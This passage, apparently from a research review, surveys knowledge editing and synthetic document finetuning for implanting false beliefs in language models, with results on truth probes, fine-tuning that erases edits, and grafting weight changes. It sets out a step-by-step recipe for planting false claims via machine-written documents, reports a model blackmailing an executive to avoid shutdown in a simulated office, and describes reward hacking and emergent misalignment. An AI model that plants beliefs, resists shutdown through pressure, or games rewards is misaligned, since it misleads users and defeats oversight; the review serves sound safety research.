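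As further evidence, Ren and colleagues report that editing scores tend to fall as R rises. Over a sequence of edits, the rank correlation between R and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. But R rises and scores fall as edits accumulate, so any quantity that grows with the number of edits would show a correlation like those for MEMIT and ROME.

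In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze the weight matrices instead of the outputs. They associate a model's general abilities with the *strongest* singular directions, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. They report that their method, REVIVE, which protects these directions, substantially preserves general abilities for up to 20,000 edits. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different matrices. But Zhang and colleagues have the better kind of evidence, because they changed the supposed cause and saw less damage.

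### A comparison with retrieval

Ren and colleagues also compared nine methods that change a model's weights or add new ones, on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The comparison included two methods that leave the weights unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in a separate table and inserts them into the activations when it receives a matching question. Selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which three of the researchers had proposed earlier, stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt.

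The models answered freely, without teacher forcing, and a larger language model judged the answers. It agreed with human judges in 96 percent of 250 cases. The first table gives reliability in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after edits made one after another, with facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset:

| Method | 10 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
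| ROME | 73 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 74 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| SCR | 97 | 91 | 85 | 84 |

ROME had already dropped to 43 percent after 20 edits and to 2 percent after 50. MEND scored 18 percent after one edit and 0 percent after ten. The test is hard for MEMIT because the edits come one at a time instead of in a batch.

The four usual measures give a fuller picture of the model after the whole dataset:

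| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Locality here appears to count *correct* answers to unrelated questions, since even the unedited model scores only 14.3. AlphaEdit lost about two fifths of those correct answers. The researchers also checked whether the outputs for unrelated questions stayed the same, token for token. With AlphaEdit, 20.7 percent did after a single edit and 1.3 percent after the whole sequence. With SCR, the figures were 64.7 and 46.0 percent, and GRACE left every output unchanged. The test is strict, because even a harmless change of wording counts as a failure.

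SCR had the best average in every comparison on these facts, but it did not have the best score on every measure. In single edits to Qwen3-14B, for example, ROME's reliability was 68.5 percent and SCR's was 49.3 percent.

Combining editing with retrieval gives more direct evidence of damage. Ren and colleagues supplied retrieved facts to a model that AlphaEdit had already edited with the whole dataset. The model's portability score was 26.8 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for the unedited model with retrieval. The edits apparently made the model worse at drawing conclusions from facts in its prompt. After 100 edits with ROME, the model scored 0 even with retrieved facts.

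Events were harder for the weight editors than single facts. Each event combines several facts, such as that Paul Wight founded a company in Bergen and appointed Martin Allen to run it. After a full sequence of event edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 14.2 percent of the questions that depended on the events, compared with 7.1 percent for the unedited model and 53.0 percent for SCR. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 56.7 to 20.0 percent, while SCR scored 50.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favors SCR, which received the original text of each event. The weight editors received fact triples that another model had extracted from the text, which may have omitted some information.

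On mathematics, the methods differed enormously. The following table gives the average score of the edited DeepSeek model on the five tests, in percent:

| Method | No edits | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

AlphaEdit also did well on three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the average score fell from 54.2 to 52.9 percent. The largest drop was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 28.8 to 24.8 percent. Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages core abilities, largely regardless of the method. Their results support this for factual questions, but AlphaEdit is a clear exception in mathematics, at least up to 100 edits.

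Reasoning can also undo an edit. After the DeepSeek model was edited to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, its reasoning began with "Dagobert?" but ended with Clovis I. Another edit was supposed to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", but the model treated Hornax as the name of the star and answered "Hercules".

AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on the model and the settings. In long sequences of edits, it scored close to zero on Llama 2 and Mistral. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising one penalty from 1 to 10 increased its reliability from 37.2 to 66.7 percent.

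Retrieval also has a drawback. An answer took about 1.7 seconds with SCR, compared with 0.8 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit needed 14 seconds for each edit, and SCR almost none. At these rates, editing the weights saves time overall once the model answers more than about 17 questions per edited fact, including questions unrelated to the edits.

### Predicting the damage

If edits disturb other facts, it would help to know in advance which ones. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a simple test called CLaRE. They run the unedited model on prompts for two facts and record the vector at the last token of each subject. They take it from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important, such as layer 9 in Llama 3. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

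score = (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

This score is the dot product that determined interference in the two-key example, adjusted for the vectors' lengths. A high score predicts that an edit to one fact will disturb the other.

The researchers checked this on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using five editing methods. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and this change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity, an earlier predictor of ripple effects. In Llama 3, CLaRE stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, whereas a full gradient takes up 32 gigabytes.

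These correlations may be too high. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which usually produces higher correlations than a random sample would. A second analysis in the paper, apparently of the same pairs, gives a correlation of 0.65 instead of 0.88 for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. The researchers also point out that a correlation does not show that the overlap causes the damage.

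The results still show where to look for side effects. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 others in a collection of 11,427 facts. Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial had almost as many such links. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links connected facts about different subjects. Testing only facts about the edited person would miss most of these links. An editor could add the facts in such a cluster to the keys that MEMIT or AlphaEdit protects, but Baser and colleagues did not try this.

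In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether the damage depends on how general a fact is. They had GPT-4o arrange knowledge of economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies, from broad concepts down to specific cases. They then changed knowledge at different levels in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training samples. The tests included reversed questions, comparisons and multi-step questions.

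They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method. Unlearning normally means training a model to lose some of its knowledge, but here they used ReLearn to replace old knowledge with new. AlphaEdit's edits tended to spread too far and change related knowledge that should have stayed the same, especially near the top of the hierarchy. ReLearn mostly had the opposite problem, and its changes often failed to reach related facts. Both methods were limited in how much they could change a model's knowledge of broad or central concepts.

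Luo and colleagues found that AlphaEdit worked well with few samples, but with more data the updated knowledge could begin to contradict the model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit also made models less accurate on questions outside the edited subject. ReLearn preserved more of their general performance but changed the target knowledge less. Some subjects, such as history, were harder to update than others. The study tested only one editing method and one unlearning method, so these differences may not apply to editing and unlearning in general. But it did include models much larger than those in most editing experiments.

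### Editors for very long sequences

Some researchers regard collapse as a flaw of older editors that better design can fix. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance for up to 2 million edits. The method rescales each edit using statistics that it keeps updating to account for changes in the model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces a successor, StableEdit, which outperformed UltraEdit on every reported measure in three models after 500,000 edits. Its developers also tested it with 2 million edits.

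Storing this many facts is possible in principle. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, 2 million facts, each containing as much information as a person's birth city, would need about 15 million bits. The second MLP matrix in a single layer of GPT-J has about 67 million weights and could hold up to about 130 million bits.

But the results at 500,000 and 2 million edits measure whether the edits worked (*editing accuracy*), not whether the model can still reason. *UltraEdit* used a language model to judge answers on only one dataset, because of the cost, and did not run this evaluation at scales such as 2 million edits.

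Tests of general abilities usually stop much earlier. *HiEdit* reports that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, did about as well after 20,000 edits as before on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits, with a larger loss on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its edits change a separate memory for short word sequences, so this result is weak evidence about editing ordinary MLP weights. A model can also do well on short tasks like these and still fail at problems that take many steps.

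Tests by other groups agree only in part. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier editors lost much of their accuracy over 4,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and that the models' general abilities tended to decline. Ren and colleagues did not include UltraEdit in their comparison. Gu, Huang and colleagues did test it in their study of surface compliance. After 1,000 edits, the model chose the new answers in multiple-choice questions only slightly more often than the unedited model did.

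## Can training on synthetic documents implant a belief?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) further trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. This imitates how the model learned its other facts, from large amounts of text in which people mention them for many reasons. It doesn't require choosing a layer or calculating a key. The version in *Believe It or Not* (2025) builds on one that Wang, Griffin and colleagues published in April 2025. The newer version can make a model use a false claim in practical work and defend it in an argument, if the claim is not too absurd.

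### From a claim to 40,000 documents

One of the test claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To implant it, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They write a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs of a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them, at about 500 tokens each.
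3. A language model criticizes each document and revises it once.
4. The researchers put a short fixed tag in front of each of the 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train a finished chat model to predict all this text, with the same loss as in its original training. The tag doesn't count toward the loss.

The universe context can specify details that a fact triple omits, such as whether the year would change length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. The documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

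The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, with r = 64 in the main experiments. For a matrix W with 8,192 rows and columns, B and A together have about 1 million entries, compared with 67 million in W. With r = 1, the correction is a column times a row, as in a ROME edit. At this setting, one pass through the documents worked much less well, but after ten passes the belief was strong again. So rank-one changes can implant a belief, although LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME changes only one.

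### Why varied documents might succeed

A simplified calculation suggests why thousands of different documents could do more than one sentence. Suppose the gradient for document i is

gᵢ = s + nᵢ

where s is the part that all the documents share, because they all assume the claim, and nᵢ comes from the wording and subject of that document. The total over N documents is

N · s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)

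If the nᵢ point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to √N, so with 40,000 documents the shared part grows 200 times as much as the rest. With 40,000 copies of one sentence, every nᵢ is the same, and the model learns the wording as thoroughly as the claim. This is only a rough picture, because real gradients change during training.

*Believe It or Not* kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents made little difference when the model was asked about the claim directly, but models trained on them did much better on questions that depended on the claim only indirectly.

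Documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with the universe context worked much better than vague or contradictory ones, while realism mattered little. Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. For plausible claims, the researchers could repeat a smaller set of documents many times without weakening the belief. But for one implausible claim, about a programming convention, belief fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of training steps.

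Surprisingly, attributing a claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference to whether models came to believe it. The researchers also labeled every document as a synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. When they asked a model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. Yet training on the labeled documents implanted plausible claims about as well as training on unlabeled ones, and belief fell only for the most absurd claims.

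A rational believer would discount a document with such a label, so the result supports Hase and colleagues' doubt that ordinary training resembles rational belief revision. The belief did not form when the researchers trained a model on chats that included an instruction to *pretend* that the false claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model went back to the truth. They suggest that it had learned to play a role and kept its own beliefs separate.

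### Twenty-four false claims

The main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model with 70 billion weights. The claims fall into four classes, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends:

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model already knows against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |
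| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | More specialized knowledge |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution | Reports of the real event, in which voters rejected the amendment |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime in Syria crushed an uprising | Nothing |

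The researchers compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that other facts hardly use. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single statements and edited each one into the model.

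Three tests measured whether the model used the claim. The first was a practical task, such as writing software for a smart oven. The second was a question about a consequence of the claim that didn't mention the claim itself, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The third was a rough estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

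SDF and prompting both did well on these tests, except on the egregious class in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly. Some effects of SDF extended to subjects far from the original claim. For instance, a model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models had trained only on English documents, but they gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

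The researchers used a second language model to classify each answer as fitting the false account or the true one. They dropped ambiguous answers, so the scores are shares of the clear ones. The scores are hard to interpret for events after the cutoff, because the unedited model's answers also tended to fit the false version. The real events had been surprising, so the model treated a world without them as more likely. Some of the consequences tested may also have appeared in the 40,000 documents, in which case the model did not have to infer them.

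AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for short facts. Its key for a subject also depends on the words before the subject. "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the state, year and topic makes the key less precise. Writing more versions of each statement did not help. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit cannot implant a detailed story, which is a different task from changing one triple.

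### Holding on under challenge

Prompting and SDF produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the claim and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

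Prompted models often gave up the false claims, while SDF models mostly kept them, except for those in the egregious class. In the debate about Kansas, the SDF model defended the invented result and attributed the narrow margin to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its training documents. The prompted model eventually apologized for telling a story that did not make sense.

The SDF models also behaved differently from an unedited model instructed to pretend that a claim was true. The instructed model did well on direct questions. But when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it dropped the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the SDF model did.

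Egregious claims produced inconsistent behavior. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Neither SDF nor prompting did well on egregious claims when the researchers presented the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. SDF tended to work better on claims that were more plausible to the model before training. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60 percent of the variation on most measures.

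More reasoning did not undo the implanted beliefs. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. No way of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position on a claim in at most 10 percent of its reasoning texts. The 1,200-token limit is modest, but beyond it the model only repeated itself. The researchers also note that current training may not teach models to question their beliefs, and that future training might.

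In three families of open models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, the implanted beliefs were at least as firm in larger models as in smaller ones. Training also implanted the claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, though the researchers used synthetic chats because they could not train these models on plain documents.

Detailed evidence was much more effective than argument against implanted beliefs. When a simulated web search returned the complete true account, the SDF models often accepted it. However, unedited models accepted the *false* account from a web search about as readily. The effect is therefore better evidence that models trust search results than that they hold implanted beliefs weakly. Either way, one good article could override the implanted claim in an agent that can browse the web.

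### Truth probes

A model could defend a claim and still represent it internally as false. To check for this, researchers use truth probes, which work like the probes for the Sokoban agent's plans but predict whether a statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the statement. Researchers fit the vector w and the offset b to statements they already know to be true or false, in effect finding a direction in which true statements score high and false ones low.

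*Believe It or Not* trained its standard probes on simple statements that put things such as companies, artists and plants into the right or wrong category, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the original answer as false.

Beliefs instilled by synthetic document finetuning and by prompting both passed the probe test for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. However, models had abandoned prompted beliefs when challenged, so a belief evidently doesn't have to be firm to pass this test. The probe may partly detect which answer the current prompt supports.

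The adversarial probes are stricter because their training examples include implanted claims. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which the model had received no extra training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could identify the false claims simply as the ones that came from synthetic documents.

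These probes detected the egregious and subtle claims but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. So a model can represent a false event in a way that a linear probe cannot distinguish from real knowledge, at least in the layer tested. The result is least impressive for events after the cutoff, because the model had no earlier knowledge to overcome.

Even when a probe can detect an implanted claim, the model may still believe it. The researchers broke an adversarial probe down into recognizable features. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography, as expected of a probe for falsehood, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to this difference. For the same reason,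 asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim.

### One model for any claim

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims, which is inconvenient for safety researchers who want to test how a model behaves under many different beliefs, such as the belief that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its system prompt. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF.

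Each training example starts with a claim in the tag, followed by a document that takes the claim for granted. The loss covers only the document:

L = −Σ log p(next token of the document | claim in the tag, document so far)

The model therefore learns to write as if the tagged claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger built a bank of about 10,000 false claims from 31 subject areas. They mixed in true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

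A belief counted only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the system prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about claims absent from the training data, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and to 86 percent after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 claims, and each further tenfold increase added roughly 10 points.

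The same generator wrote both the training and test claims, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate started lower, at about 16 percent after 100 training claims, but rose to about 60 percent after 4,000. Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, give more reason for doubt. It acted on the claims about 90 percent of the time, but mostly by openly following the tag, and it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases.

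The 8-billion-weight model used the claims in estimates and causal questions nearly as well as models trained by ordinary SDF on a single claim, but it was less firm when challenged. In one test, where the user twice insisted that authoritative sources contradicted the claim, the prompt-conditioned model stuck to the claim in 47 percent of conversations. That was more than the original model's 0.6 percent but less than with ordinary SDF. The prompt-conditioned model was also weak on events after the cutoff, the easiest class for ordinary SDF. It knew nothing else about these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

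To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words. At layer l, a matrix J_l approximates how the model's final vector responds to a change in the current one:

J_l ≈ ∂h_final / ∂h_l

Multiplying h_l by J_l and applying the model's output matrix gives a ranking of tokens, some of which may never appear in the answer. The researchers counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model has read the tag:

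| Model | Claim in the tag | Words for falsehood in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF on one claim | The false claim it learned | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model did not register tagged claims as false. But the training weakened the signal for false statements outside the tag too, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The method may therefore make a model less sensitive to false statements in its system prompt generally. The count also did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend, with a rank correlation of 0.03 across 80 claims.

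Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag, and 0 otherwise. With this training, it resisted the user's objections in 55 percent of conversations, up from 47 percent, and cited the prompt less often on other tests. But the reward was almost identical to their measure of belief, so a model could score well on both either by believing the claim or by learning not to mention where the claim came from. In one failed run, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 100 percent.

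The intended application has not worked yet. In a simulated office, the 27-billion-weight model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. After the extra reinforcement learning, it did so in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim, 8 of 120 with a claim in the tag that the office was real, and 13 of 120 with the same text in the ordinary system prompt. The model rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the claim could remove little suspicion.

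### What else the training changes

Training a model on 40,000 documents about one subject tends to make that subject appear in its answers to other questions. One claim in *Believe It or Not* concerns Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After plain SDF, a model's answer about what to consider in choosing a career in health policy might mention the drug.

The web pages and the tag in step 4 reduce this problem. Training on the web pages helps the model keep writing about other things. The tag marks the synthetic documents, so the model can learn their content without learning to produce it everywhere. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

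The subject also leaves traces in activations on unrelated text, an effect that Minder and colleagues studied in 2025. To measure it, researchers run the original and the trained model on the same ordinary web pages and take the average difference in activations:

d = average of (h_trained − h_original)

With plain SDF, translating d into words produced many terms related to the implanted claim, although the web pages were unrelated to it. Adding more of d to the trained model's activations made it write text resembling its training documents. Mixing more web pages into the training data weakened these traces and preserved the belief, but required more computation. Using fewer synthetic documents weakened both the traces and the belief.

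SDF can also make a model more willing to accept that invented things exist. Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this, which Sutradhar and Roger applied to their models. The test asks whether something is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The separation score is the average p for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. One set of fictional things contains famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and the other contains newly invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite.

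| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average p for new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The scores fell because the models now gave unfamiliar made-up things a substantial chance of being real, while p for real things stayed at about 0.95. This change makes sense after training on confidently written documents full of invented researchers and institutes. The prompt-conditioned model may have done better partly because its training included ordinary questions with the original model's answers. Standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics showed no clear loss for either method, so they would not have revealed the problem. In May 2026, Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published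 practical lessons from SDF. Sutradhar and Roger cite these lessons as further evidence that the training can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the claim.

When a model acquires a new belief, some changes in its other beliefs are desirable. For example, a model that believes a new planet was discovered in 2025 should also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to study whether this happens.

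Other shifts are harder to justify. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, a different method from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The models' views shifted less on questions further from the subjects of those conversations, but the training still affected their behavior on a separate task that measured gender bias. If SDF works similarly, questions about neighboring beliefs could miss changes that appear only when the model performs a task.

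## Can a belief be held in place, or kept out, while a model goes on learning?

Developers usually keep changing a model after they edit it, by fine-tuning it for new tasks, giving it search tools or training it further with reinforcement learning. An edit or training on synthetic documents sets a belief once, which requires only that the model treat a claim as true just afterward. Constraining the belief is harder, because every later version of the model must also treat the claim as true, whatever evidence appears in the prompt and whatever the model can infer from its other knowledge. Keeping a belief out likewise requires that no later version come to hold it.

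A passage in the prompt overrode most of AlphaEdit's edits, and a web search often overrode claims that SDF had implanted. Further training and the model's own inferences are harder to guard against than new evidence of this kind, because they can change a belief without anyone mentioning it.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, fine-tuned them on other material, and then tested the edited facts again. The fine-tuning data were mostly common-sense questions that had nothing to do with the edits. The researchers compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives reliability in percent after 1,000 edits with facts from ZsRE, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion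 weights:

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

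No type of fine-tuning reliably preserved the edits. Full fine-tuning left nearly all the edits in GPT-J intact but removed most of those in Llama 2. MEND's edits lost 18 to 19 points under DoRA in GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Losses tended to grow with the number of edits. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA reduced reliability from 89.8 to 50.0 percent.

In most comparisons, AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit protects old facts by writing new ones into directions that the model's other knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also makes the edits more fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions without raising its own loss.

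When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old fact does not always return. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". On CounterFact, where random answers would score 50 percent, the unedited Llama 2 scored 20 percent. After full fine-tuning, the edited models scored about 48 percent in nearly every condition, which suggests that the training had damaged both the old and new associations.

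Freezing the edited layers might seem an easy way to protect an edit, but it did not work. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, reliability fell from 100 to 60.3 percent when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the *other* layers. An edit makes a matrix Ŵ return the value v* for the key k*. If training changes earlier layers, the same subject produces a slightly different key, k* + e, and the matrix returns

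Ŵ(k* + e) = v* + Ŵe

although nobody has changed Ŵ. Later layers may also come to treat v* differently.

Fine-tuning only the edited layers reduced reliability to 57.8 percent, while fine-tuning all the layers left it at 90.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training some of the layers erases more edits than training all of them. The comparison is doubtful because their main results for the same model, editor and number of edits give 52.4 percent for LoRA and 56.9 percent for DoRA, and the 90.6 percent figure matches their result for GPT2-XL.

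These results are also a problem for anyone who wants to remove an edit. An attacker could publish a model with false facts edited into it, and a company that fine-tuned the model for its own purposes could not count on the fine-tuning to remove them.

### Adding the belief again

Instead of making a belief survive training, a developer can save the weight change that produced it and add it again afterwards. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this grafting. They start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training then turns a base model into a chat assistant. The researchers train the base model on synthetic documents, record the weight change Δ, and add it to the finished assistant:

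θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side describes a model that learned the documents first and then received the usual post-training. It is an approximation, because real post-training would have started from different weights and might have changed them differently.

Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief reached 82 with grafting and 93 with ordinary SDF on the finished assistant. But the average score on tests of general ability was 78.9 for the original model, 78.1 with grafting and 63.6 with ordinary SDF. Stopping ordinary SDF early, when belief had reached 84, raised its ability score only to 66.3. Grafting also avoided about three quarters of the tendency to treat invented things as real.

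A single saved change could work on many versions of a model. Nutter and colleagues added the same Δ to each of the saved versions of OLMo-3-32B that its developers released from several stages of post-training. The trained behavior, a concern for animal welfare, carried over every time but was weaker than with ordinary SDF. On the final chat version, it scored 42 out of 100, compared with 57 for ordinary SDF. A test with one training run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, also succeeded.

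Nutter and colleagues also ran the full sequence once, training the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal welfare documents and then post-training it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. Afterwards the model still assigned a probability of about 95 percent to the documents' invented organizations and people being real, compared with 53 percent for a model that had never seen the documents. The behavior persisted less strongly, scoring 46, compared with 29 without the documents and 66 when the documents came last. Commercial post-training uses far more data, so it could erode more of what the documents taught.

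Evidence from a larger model suggests that it does. Cho and colleagues (2026) had trained Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights, on documents about a constitution, a statement of the values an AI system should follow. Nutter and colleagues tested released versions in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did; the figures before instruction tuning come from Cho and colleagues:

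| Version | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitutional documents | 19 | 37 | 45 |
| Documents before post-training | 0 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Change grafted on afterwards | not tested | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Post-training undid much of what the documents had achieved, and grafting restored it. But the researchers never trained the grafted model any further, so its low rates do not show that the values would last. Grafting means repeating an intervention after each round of training, which is practical for a company that controls every version of its model, but not for weights that other people can download and retrain.

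### A belief that did not guide later learning

A model can also go on stating a belief that does not affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a belief about reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

A model that learns a narrow bad behavior, such as hacking, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. This is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 with a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing it. The model also gave harmful and deceptive answers on other subjects. To counter this, developers can use inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction during training that the bad behavior is acceptable in this case. The model still learns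 the behavior but generalizes it less, presumably because following an instruction gives the model little reason to behave the same way elsewhere.

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a belief implanted beforehand could do the same job:

1. They generated about 56,000 documents, with 200 million tokens in total, in which reward hacking is compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and repair flaws.
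2. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text.
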